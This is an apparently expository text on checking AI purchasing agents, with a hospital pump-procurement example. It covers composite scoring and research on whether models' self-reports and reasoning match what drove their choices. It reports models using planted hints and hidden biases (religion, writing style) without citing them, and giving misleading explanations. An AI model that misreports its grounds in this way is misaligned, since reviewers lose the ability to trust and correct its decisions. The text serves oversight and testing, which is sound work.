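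Because these models are open, Atkinson and colleagues could also compare the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. The similarity between the two sets of parts averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that an accurate report and the choice it describes tend to have a common cause, and counts against the idea that the model recalls a separate fact about itself. It doesn't prove that the model monitors its own decisions, since a single stored preference could produce both. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't confirm that an individual model reports accurately. A hospital that rents its model can't use the method at all.

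In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied models' existing preferences without instilling new ones. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, then named the attribute that had mattered most. From one set of choices, they estimated how much weight the model gave each attribute, then used those weights to predict its choices on new problems and the attribute behind each choice. They predicted 80% of the choices correctly, but the model named the predicted attribute only 61% of the time. That rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software problems without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on public policy problems with it.

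Some of these mismatches were near-ties. The disagreement rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To find out which answer was better when the two differed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the estimated attribute changed the choice in 59% of 314 such cases, compared with 36% for the stated attribute. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what drove the choice than the agent's stated reason, though far from perfect.

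When the researchers asked the same model in a fresh session to score each attribute's importance, its answers varied less between repeats but matched the estimates no better (61%). A reviewer who gets the same explanation five times has therefore learned little about whether it is true. The reviewer also can't rely on a model's own account of how likely it was to choose B. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model states differ from those implied by its choices.

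### Whether written reasoning gives the real grounds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out what decided the answer, though a reviewer might trust it more than a summary written afterwards because it comes before the choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

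An agent's written reasoning may also have little effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting single steps from their reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, it changed less than 18% of the time when they judged the sentiment of a text or solved mathematics problems. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions.

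A step can still be true even if the model could do without it. The question may be easy enough to answer without that step, or another step may contain the same information, which is also why removal tests fail on duplicate sources. But a reviewer who finds an error in one step can't assume that it affected the choice, or that correcting it would lead to a better one.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on models' decisions that the models' reasoning never cites as grounds. They gave seven models pairs of applications for loans, jobs and university places. The applications in each pair differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They reported an influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision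 changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions on two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religion. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and acceptable in the other, given the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Two Gemma models approved formally written applications three to four percentage points more often than informal ones. A purchasing agent could similarly favour the supplier with the most polished prose.

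These influences were all small, between 1.5 and 6 points, and some may have other causes, because the language model that wrote the pairs sometimes changed more than one thing. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate influences for this reason. In their one comparison, training in reasoning did not make models more open, as QwQ-32B cited the tested factors about as often as a related model without such training.

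### The case for reading it anyway

Despite these failures, self-reports contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do next. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is their accuracy without it and *a*<sub>1</sub> their accuracy with it, the score is

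(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *a*<sub>0</sub>),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the score is one third. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by the model itself also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger.

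*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that trained models explain themselves better than other models can explain them, although models don't always have this ability without training. Singh and colleagues reply that the architecture produces such an advantage, because a model can use its own internal signals without translating them. This is a reason not to call the ability introspection, but the explanations are no less useful to a reviewer.

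Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of the explanations they tested were highly misleading, meaning that all five models asked to predict the next answer got it wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations were least helpful on such moral dilemmas (6%) and most helpful for predicting diabetes (43%). Nobody has measured this for purchasing decisions.

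These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can convey the main grounds for a decision while omitting a small influence. In a decision as close as the one between A and B, a small influence can change the winner. The officer should therefore read the self-report for ideas about what to check, such as a criterion that nobody asked for, but should not treat it as proof.

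### Three checks

The first check compares the self-report with the trace. The reviewer looks for the log entry that records each claimed action and the step that established each claimed result, such as "the fault rates are comparable". The reviewer then searches the trace for important events that the report omits, especially dropped offers, failed file accesses and departures from the plan. A person can do all of this for a single purchase. An agent that produces many reports needs an automatic check, which the hospital should first validate against a person's judgement on a sample. The alternative is to generate the report from checked trace entries, as Vineis and colleagues do.

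The second check extends the earlier faithfulness test by changing one attribute and observing whether the choice and the stated reason change together. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) bases its definition of faithfulness on the same idea, comparing how much a factor actually affects the answer with how much the explanation implies it does. Suppose the model that chooses directly has picked B and stated its weights as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The tester raises B's price from €1,400 to €2,000, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the agent repeatedly. Under the stated weights, B's total falls to 0.51, so the agent should now choose A, which scores 0.58. Instead, it chooses C in nearly every run and still writes that safety counted most.

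The agent switched suppliers, but not to the one its stated weights favor, so it can't have used those weights. A tester who checked only whether the choice changed would have passed the agent. Testers should therefore write down which option they expect before each run.

The tester should also change things that the self-report doesn't mention. For example, the tester could write two versions of 100 sets of offers, keeping the figures the same but putting B's offer in polished prose in one version and plain notes in the other. Suppose that in 15 sets the agent chooses B only in the polished version, and in three sets only in the plain version. If style made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of a split at least that uneven. The tester then checks whether the agent cited style as a reason in any of those 18 sets.

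The third check estimates the weights from many choices and compares them with the stated ones. The tester invents a few hundred pairs of offers with random fault rates, prices and delivery times within the usual ranges. The agent chooses from each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models may favour whichever option comes first. The tester then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the numbers *b* that best predict the choices in the formula

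log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub>.

Here *p* is the probability that the agent chooses the first offer, and *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and *d*<sub>3</sub> are the first offer's leads over the second in its normalised scores for faults, price and delivery. The number *b*<sub>0</sub> absorbs any preference for the first position. Suppose the other three come out as 8, 10 and 2. Only their proportions matter, so the tester divides each by their sum, 20, and gets weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. These explain the strange result of the second check:

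| Offer | Total with stated weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Total with estimated weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| B at €1,400 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| B at €2,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Both sets of weights select B at the original price, so no one could have found the difference from the real offers alone. Price mattered most in the actual decision, and A, the safest supplier, came last. But an officer who believed the stated weights would think that safety mattered most and that B had narrowly beaten A.

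Before relying on the estimated weights, the tester should hold back some of the pairs and check that the weights predict the agent's choices on them. If they predict badly, the agent may not be using anything like a weighted sum. It might reject every pump above a certain fault rate, which no set of weights would describe correctly. The estimates also describe the agent's average behaviour on invented offers, so they can't show whether a sentence in B's real brochure swayed this decision. To find that out, the tester has to change the real offers, as in the second check. The tester needs to repeat the third check whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes its instructions.

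If the hospital keeps the scoring program, the weights are in a file and nobody needs to estimate them. The checks then apply to the judgements the model still makes, such as whether an offer is complete enough to score.

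## Building a composite score that can be read correctly

The meaning of a weight in a composite score depends on the criteria, the scales and the rule for combining them. Most people who read the scoring program's weights of 0.5 for faults, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for delivery will wrongly conclude that safety makes up half of the decision. B's win with the worst fault rate suggests that it doesn't.

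### Choosing the criteria

If two criteria measure the same thing, the composite score counts it twice. Suppose the hospital adds the total value of the order as a fourth criterion, also with a weight of 0.3. That value is the price multiplied by the number of pumps, so every supplier gets its price score a second time. After the program divides the weights by their new sum of 1.3, B's lead over A grows from 0.02 to 0.15, even though nobody has changed their mind about price and faults still have the largest single weight, at 0.38.

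Overlap is harder to spot when the criteria are phrased differently. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the checklists that language models use to grade text, in which a single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria and earns three points. In another of the paper's examples, a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each worth as much as being correct.

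To find overlaps, the designer can ask of each pair of criteria whether the hospital would still care about one if the other were settled. Correlated criteria don't necessarily overlap. Safer pumps may well cost more, but the hospital cares about both safety and cost.

Reviewers also tend to overlook missing criteria. Leaving a criterion out of a weighted sum, such as how long nurses need to learn the new pump, has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and reviewers can't tell from the total that anything is missing, even if it is reported to two decimals.

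### Putting the criteria on one scale

The most common method is min-max normalisation, according to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite indices such as university league tables. It converts a figure *X* to

(*X* − min)/(max − min).

Where less is better, as with all three pump criteria, the program subtracts the result from 1.

A's fault score of 0.8 means only that A is 80% of the way from ten faults, the limit the hospital chose, to none. A reviewer may misread it as a grade, as if A were 80% safe. If the scale ran to 20 faults, B's lead would grow from 0.02 to 0.12. If it ran to eight, A would win by 0.03. Moving the end of a scale has the same effect as changing a weight, even though it looks like a technical setting.

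Many programs use the best and worst figures on offer as the ends of each scale, so that nobody has to choose them. Two faults then score 1 and six score 0, €1,400 scores 1 and €2,600 scores 0, and four weeks score 1 and ten score 0. With the same offers and weights, A now gets 0.57, B 0.50 and C 0.40, so A wins.

If C then withdraws, A and B tie at 0.50, even though C was in last place and the other two offers haven't changed. C had the slowest delivery, and without it A is the slowest, so A's delivery score falls from 0.33 to 0. Adding an offer can also change the result. Suppose a fourth supplier offers a pump with 20 faults, at C's price and delivery time. The worst fault rate is now 20, so B's six faults score 0.78 instead of 0, and B wins with 0.89 to A's 0.57. A supplier who knew the method could arrange for a friendly company to submit such an offer.

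Standardisation, the main alternative, subtracts the average from each figure and divides the result by the standard deviation. The average and standard deviation both depend on the set of offers, so standardisation has the same weakness. For the pumps, it also ranks A first and produces a tie when C withdraws.

With fixed ranges, each supplier's score depends only on its own offer. But someone has to choose the ranges before seeing the offers, and be able to justify them. The program also needs a rule for offers outside the ranges. If it gives every fault rate above ten a score of 0, a pump with a fault rate of 12 gets the same score as one with a rate of 40, so the program should flag such offers for a person to review.

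### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, a weight helps determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. One extra fault per 1,000 device-years lowers a pump's fault score by 0.1 and its total by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One extra euro lowers its price score by 1/2,000 and its total by 0.3/2,000 = 0.00015. A supplier can therefore make up for the extra fault by cutting the price of each pump by 0.05/0.00015, or about €333. By the same arithmetic, a cut of €67 per pump makes up for a week's delay.

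These rates express the result in euros, which a purchasing officer can judge more easily than a lead of 0.02. B has four more faults than A, which at about €333 each count as €1,333 against it per pump. It is €1,200 cheaper and delivers four weeks earlier, which is worth another €267. B is therefore ahead by about €133 per pump.

The hospital can also ask whether €333 is a sensible price for one extra fault per 1,000 device-years. If a pump lasts ten years, that rate amounts to 0.01 extra faults over its life, so the weights imply a price of about €33,000 per fault. A head of patient safety can say whether that is too low for a fault that delivers an overdose, or too high for one that only sets off an alarm. This makes the price more useful to review than the claim that safety "is 50% of the decision", which nobody can usefully assess.

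Changing the scale changes the exchange rates even though the weights stay the same:

| Scale | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | One fault is worth | One week is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | €333 | €67 |
| Best to worst on offer | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | €500 | €133 |
| Best to worst on offer, without C | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | €500 | €200 |

When C withdrew, the exchange rate for a week's delay rose by half, which is why A lost its lead. The weights alone don't show this change, so the hospital should publish the exchange rates beside them.

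People usually set weights by importance. In one common procedure, experts divide 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to those they consider more important. Paruolo and colleagues observe that practitioners know weights don't measure importance but still collect them as if they did. If an expert gives safety 50 tokens before anyone has fixed the scale, those tokens don't yet specify how much a safety fault should change the composite score.

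Asking for choices may work better. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people, on average, conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately through example choices than through descriptions, and that as few as two choices could be as useful as a description. The hospital could ask its staff to choose between a pump with three faults for €2,300 and one with five faults for €1,700, with equal delivery times. Anyone who picks the first values avoiding a fault at €300 or more, and further questions can narrow the figure.

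### Weight and influence

Exchange rates don't show which criterion separates the suppliers. If all three pumps had four faults, safety would still have half the weight but no effect on the choice. In these offers, safety contributes between 0.20 and 0.40 to the totals, a spread of 0.20. Price contributes between 0.06 and 0.24, a spread of 0.18. Price therefore separates the suppliers almost as much as safety does, despite its much smaller weight.

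Paruolo and colleagues measure this influence with what they call the main effect. For a total *y* and a criterion score *x<sub>i</sub>*, it is

*S<sub>i</sub>* = V(E(*y* | *x<sub>i</sub>*))/V(*y*),

where V is the variance and E(*y* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) is the average total among options with a given score on criterion *i*. It gives the share of the variation in the totals that would disappear, on average, if every option had the same score on that criterion. If the total rises in a straight line with the score, the main effect is simply their squared correlation.

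In the paper's example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each with a weight of one third. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each. The variance of the total is (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications account for 7/9 of it, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each, so publications have seven times the influence of teaching despite the equal weights. (The paper prints 1/63 instead of 1/9, which must be a slip, since its own general formula gives 1/9 and the shares of uncorrelated scores add up to 1.)

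Even if the dean standardises all three scores to a variance of 1, they can still influence the total unequally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, for example, their main effects are 0.66 each, while that of publications is 0.23. Someone who is good at teaching tends to be good at administration too, so the two scores push the total in the same direction. A researcher could fairly complain that the dean's formula gives teaching about three times as much influence as research.

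The same thing happens in published indices. The last column below shows the largest gap between a criterion's intended and measured influence, where 0 is a perfect match. Both influences are expressed relative to a leading criterion.

| Index | Intended | Measured | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Four indicators with weights from 0.11 to 0.33 | Main effects from 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.63 |
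| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three equal parts | Main effects from 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | 20% for the ratio of teachers to students | 9% of the sum of the main effects | 0.42 |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Five equal parts | Main effects from 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Two parts with equal weights of 2/7 | About two thirds for one, less than a tenth for the other | 0.91 |

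In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators rank countries in much the same order, so changing the weights would make little difference. In the Sustainable Society Index, countries that do well on some parts tend to do badly on others.

Designers can try to calculate the weights from the influence they want each criterion to have. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula for standardised criteria. If *R* is the table of correlations between the criteria and *W* lists the square roots of the intended shares of influence, the weights are proportional to *R*<sup>−1</sup>*W*. In the paper's simulations, these weights gave every criterion exactly the intended relative influence, however unevenly the criteria were correlated.

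The formula can produce negative weights, though. Suppose a hospital wants fault rates to have four times the influence of repair costs, and the scores on the two have a correlation of 0.7. The square roots of the intended influences are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the weights are in the ratio 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4. Because repair costs get a negative weight, a supplier that made its repairs cheaper would lose points. Paruolo and colleagues used essentially the same algebra and found that four of the five indices they tried it on needed negative weights. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41 for the two parts that were meant to have equal influence.

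The method can't be used for the pumps, because a correlation table for three criteria has no inverse when there are only three suppliers. It would also be unsuitable because, if the hospital has decided that a fault is worth €333, that stays true when the suppliers happen to have similar fault rates. The main effect is more useful for checking an agent that scores hundreds of offers. If safety explains almost none of the variation in the agent's totals, the people who rely on the agent should know.

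### Combining the scores

A weighted sum allows full compensation, meaning that a low enough price can make up for any fault rate on the scale. Several remedies exist, and they lead to different winners.

| Remedy | Result for the pumps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum on fixed scales | B 0.60, A 0.58, C 0.55 | Compensation remains |
| Limit of five faults, then a weighted sum | A 0.58, C 0.55, B excluded | A tiny difference at the limit decides everything |
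| Weighted geometric mean | B 0.57, C 0.55, A 0.50 | The exchange rate differs from offer to offer |
| Weighted vote between pairs of offers | A beats C, and B ties with both | The size of a difference no longer counts |
| No total | No winner | The officer has to make the trade-off |

A minimum threshold is the most direct answer to someone on the ward who thinks no discount should offset a certain fault rate. It is also easy to explain because it is an if-then rule. But fault counts vary by chance. Even if B's true rate is six, it would report a rate of five or less over 4,000 device-years about one time in four. The hospital has to set the threshold before it sees the offers, and it should refer cases close to the threshold to a person.

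The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. For B that is 0.4<sup>0.5</sup> × 0.8<sup>0.3</sup> × 0.8<sup>0.2</sup> = 0.57. Very low scores pull the total down sharply, and the United Nations adopted a geometric mean for the Human Development Index in 2010 to make its three parts less interchangeable. A hospital might choose this method to protect safety, yet it ranks A, the safest pump, last. The formula penalises a low score on any criterion, and A's lowest score, 0.2 for price, is below B's lowest, 0.4 for faults. The exchange rate between faults and price is also no longer fixed. One fault is worth about €670 close to B's offer, but only about €80 close to A's.

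A weighted vote compares offers in pairs and gives each criterion's full weight to the offer that does better on it. Paruolo and colleagues suggest methods of this kind because the weights then express importance. But a price difference of €1 counts as much as one of €1,200, which is hard to justify in a purchase.

They also advise index makers to consider publishing no total when the parts conflict strongly. A reviewer would then see the nine figures and have to choose. This keeps the conflict visible and is workable for one purchase, but the officer may unknowingly weigh the criteria differently next month. Omitting the total may also conflict with a public buyer's duty to publish its weights. For the pumps, the best combination is probably a published fault limit, then a weighted sum on fixed scales, shown with its exchange rates. An agent that places thousands of small orders can use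 the same scheme.

### When a language model gives the scores

Some criteria, such as the quality of a supplier's training plan, have no measured figure and require judgement, so the agent may ask a language model to score them. The overlap problem then appears as the halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in models that graded essays. After accounting for real differences between the essays, it found that the remaining correlation between criteria averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. These figures are hard to interpret, because the correlation for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one statistical calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Even so, it takes little extra effort to have the model score each criterion in a separate run, using only the relevant passages.

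Models also judge some criteria much more reliably than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models came closest to human raters when the description of a score referred to something visible in the text. They did worse when the description's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits or the texts they were used to. "The plan includes at least two hours of practice per nurse" is therefore a better criterion than "the training is thorough".

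Heavily weighted criteria are not necessarily scored more reliably. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two models' verdicts on research reports, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.53 on core criteria, 0.57 on supporting ones and 0.48 on optional extras. Simple percentages of agreement can hide weak reliability. If two models call almost every answer safe, they will almost always agree, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that this is little evidence that either can recognise an unsafe one.

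Agreement on the total score also doesn't show that the scores for individual criteria are reliable. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three people score 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria. Essays by language models scored 18.35 points out of 100 higher than those by students, and spelling and register accounted for 44.7% of the gap. Averaged over the three readers, the total scores had a reliability of 0.82, but reliability was only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing, the two criteria where students scored higher. The sample had only six student essays, so it is weak evidence about students in general, but it shows that a few simple criteria can easily have a large effect on a total score.

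One response is to give uncertain judgements less weight. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a curt answer that outscores a kind one by four points to three because the model wrongly rates the curt answer's tone as empathetic. Its method prompts the model with six wordings of each criterion and reduces the judgement's weight if the answers vary, using human-labelled cases to decide by how much. With one model, agreement with human preferences rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on one benchmark and from 62.5% to 75.9% on another.

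This remedy has a serious drawback for a purchase, because the weights depend on the answer as well as the criterion, so the same criterion could count differently for A and B. If A's safety report were hard to read, safety would count for less in A's total, even though A is the safest supplier. It is better to keep the weights fixed, show the uncertainty beside each score and have a person check the doubtful scores.

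Designers sometimes ask a model for the weights as well. Yang and colleagues found that asking for all of them at once was barely better than using equal weights, and slightly worse on two of six benchmarks. Asking which of two criteria matters more, pair by pair, and computing weights from the answers raised agreement with human preferences by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights. Their criteria are all pass or fail, so each weight only has to value one change, from fail to pass. Faults and euros vary in amount, so judging safety more important than cost doesn't determine how many euros a fault is worth.

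### Trade-offs that nobody stated

An agent that is given no weights still trades criteria off against each other when it picks a winner. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had 17 language models choose between products in more than 80,000 trials. Customer ratings nearly decided their choices, although ratings are often a poor guide to quality. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how many extra Hong Kong dollars each model would pay for a hotel room with a harbour view, and the models generally valued the view less than people did. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) takes the same approach to hospital planning. Its agents act as patient, physician and manager without being given weights, and the researchers infer the weights from the agents' choices.

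Having the model score the criteria first doesn't solve this if the model also gives the overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of variation in models' overall verdicts explained by their criterion scores ranged from 74% for GPT-4o-mini down to 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, even with curves and interactions allowed. A reviewer who reads the DeepSeek model's criterion scores therefore learns very little about its verdict. Ordinary code should compute the total from the criterion scores instead.

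In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when a decision requires a trade-off that nobody has specified. They generated pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as sums and unit conversions, and scored them on five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In the main test, the models saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion, so they could not misjudge the text. Under the instructions, an answer won if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, the model had to reply that the case was undecided. The instructions explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

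Six open models, with reasoning switched off, correctly handled all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these choices depended only on which answer came first. In 577 cases, a model kept its choice when the order was reversed, and every time it had picked the answer that was ahead on more criteria. The instructions had banned this kind of majority vote. Under that rule, pump B would beat pump A by two criteria to one, and safety would count no more than delivery.

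In a related test covering every possible pattern of scores, three models made only two such errors in 9,720 judgements when reasoning was on and the rule was stated. Reasoning helped less when the instructions left out the rule. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers and had the rule, it named no winner in any of 400 conflicts. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176, and 119 of those responses left out the assumption behind the choice. The hospital therefore still has to state a rule, which a capable model can then follow almost perfectly.

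Pan and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require exact weights. The organisation specifies which weightings it would accept, and the program names a winner only if the same option wins under all of them. For two options whose scores differ by *x*, the program computes the smallest and largest values of *w* · *x*, the weighted sum of the differences, over all accepted weightings *w*. The first option wins if both values are positive, the second wins if both are negative, and otherwise the program leaves the case undecided.

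Suppose the hospital's staff agree only that faults should have a weight of 0.4 to 0.6, price 0.2 to 0.4 and delivery 0.1 to 0.3. B's lead over A then ranges from −0.08, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, to 0.12, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agreed ranges don't determine whether A or B is better. C doesn't come first under any permitted weighting, so the agent can set it aside and bring A and B to the officer. If the officer then decides that avoiding a fault is worth €333, the record should show that this decision, not the agreed ranges, determined the choice.

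On 30,425 human comparisons of AI answers, requiring that the winner not be behind on any criterion decided 78.0% of cases. Allowing each of the four criteria a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5%, but people's overall verdicts contradicted 3.9% of the added decisions, compared with 0.9% of the others. Raising the maximum weight for safety to 0.55 left undecided all 238 cases in which the apparent winner was behind only on safety. A hospital might want that, though a true veto still needs a separate threshold.

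Ranges based on example choices did less well. In a separate dataset, where the researchers used up to four choices per person, 15.1% of the added decisions contradicted the person's own verdict. The scores mattered even more, because a correct rule can't make up for scores that the responsible person would not have given. When the program replaced a person's criterion scores with the average of other people's, disagreement with that person's verdict rose from 0.6% to 28.8%.

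### A scoring formula with confidence built in

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, describes a system whose total mixes several of these things together. Four language-model agents with different roles propose options, criticise them, drop any that another option clearly beats, and score the rest. The total for option *o* is

Total(*o*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *s<sub>d,o,k</sub>* × *c<sub>d</sub>* × *e<sub>d</sub>* × *f<sub>d</sub>*,

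where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k* and *s<sub>d,o,k</sub>* is the score from agent *d*. The other three factors are the agent's confidence, the strength of its evidence and how well its expertise fits the criterion.

A low total can therefore mean that an option is bad or that the agents were unsure about it. As written, the formula has one confidence value per agent, which would only change how much that agent counts. But the agents score each criterion separately, and a designer could easily record a confidence with each score. Suppose an agent rates option A's safety at 8 with a confidence of 0.5 and option B's at 5 with a confidence of 0.9, and the other factors are 1. A gets 4.0 and B gets 4.5, so B is ahead on safety even though the agent considers A much safer. Dividing each option's sum by the total of its multipliers would give a weighted average and put A ahead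 again. Even then, the reviewer should see the scores and the confidence in separate columns.

The total also often does not decide the winner. The system accepts a result if the leading option is far enough ahead, if enough agents back it, or if no serious objection remains. If none of these holds when the rounds run out, the system applies a series of fallback rules. The first selects the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons, and the last has one agent pick from the top two. In Prakash's tests on 45 tasks, 51% of runs ended in the fallback. A reviewer who receives a winner and a table of totals will assume that the highest total won, so the record has to name the rule used to choose the winner.

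## Explaining one score to a reviewer

The scoring program has given supplier B 0.60 and supplier A 0.58, and the officer who has to sign the order wants to know why B came first. Even if the weights, scales and figures are settled, the designer still has to choose how to explain the result, and some accurate explanations would mislead the officer about why B won.

### Why B and not A

Anyone who asks "Why B?" has some alternative in mind. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of work on explaining computer-generated plans, calls this alternative the foil. The officer may name it in full, as in "Why B and not A?", or in part, as in "Why not a supplier with fewer faults?", which covers both A and C. If the officer names no alternative, the foil is every other option. According to the survey, the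 answer should let the officer verify that the chosen option is at least as good as the foil.

When the score is a weighted sum, a contrastive explanation takes one subtraction and one multiplication per criterion. The last row below uses the exchange rates implied by the weights, €333 per fault and €67 per week.

| B compared with A | Safety | Price | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in score | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 | |
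| Difference times weight | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| The same in euros per pump | −1,333 | +1,200 | +267 | +133 |

B's low price doesn't quite make up for its faults. Delivery, which has the smallest weight and makes the smallest contribution, puts B ahead.

A shortened explanation can easily leave out a small reason that decided the result. In 1994 David Klein and Edward Shortliffe described how a program could explain advice of this kind by comparing the weighted differences and mentioning the criteria that stand out. For the pumps, safety and price stand out, so the explanation would be that B is less safe but much cheaper. Those two contributions add up to −0.02, which favours A, so an officer who checked the explanation would conclude that the agent had made a mistake in choosing B. Before dropping a small reason, the program should therefore check that the remaining ones still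 produce the same winner.

Christophe Labreuche's 2011 framework also tests whether the weights explain the result, by comparing it with the result equal weights would give. With equal weights, B would score 0.67 and A 0.53. The hospital's weights favour A and cut B's lead from 0.13 to 0.02, so they don't explain why B won.

Chakraborti and colleagues add that people often need an explanation because their model of the problem differs from the system's. An officer who believes that safety counts for half of the decision first needs to know the exchange rate between faults and euros, while a colleague who helped set the weights may only need to know that B delivers four weeks sooner.

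### Baselines and Shapley values

Many explanation tools leave out the foil and list how much each criterion contributed to B's score. Such a list still compares B with some baseline, and the contributions depend on which baseline is used.

| B compared with | Safety | Price | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| The average of the three suppliers | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
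| The worst offer on the scales | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.16 | +0.60 |
| The best offer on the scales | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.40 |

All five rows are correct. B's sales staff could truthfully report that safety added 0.20 to B's score, because six faults are better than the scale's worst rate of ten. The average is a common baseline, but it depends on which suppliers are compared. If a fourth supplier with a safety score of 0 joined, B's safety contribution would shrink from −0.10 to about −0.03, although its pumps would be no safer. Every list of contributions should therefore include its baseline. For the officer, the best baseline is the strongest rival, because that is what the hospital would buy instead.

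Shapley values can divide credit among criteria as well as among sources. The program switches from the baseline's scores to B's one criterion at a time, and averages each criterion's effect over all six possible orders. In a weighted sum, switching the price score from A's to B's adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 whether price comes first or last, so there is nothing to average. The Shapley value of criterion *i* is just

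*φ<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*),

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight, *x<sub>i</sub>* B's score and *b<sub>i</sub>* the baseline's. The contributions in the table are Shapley values already, and a designer who buys a tool to compute them for a weighted sum gets nothing that a spreadsheet wouldn't give.

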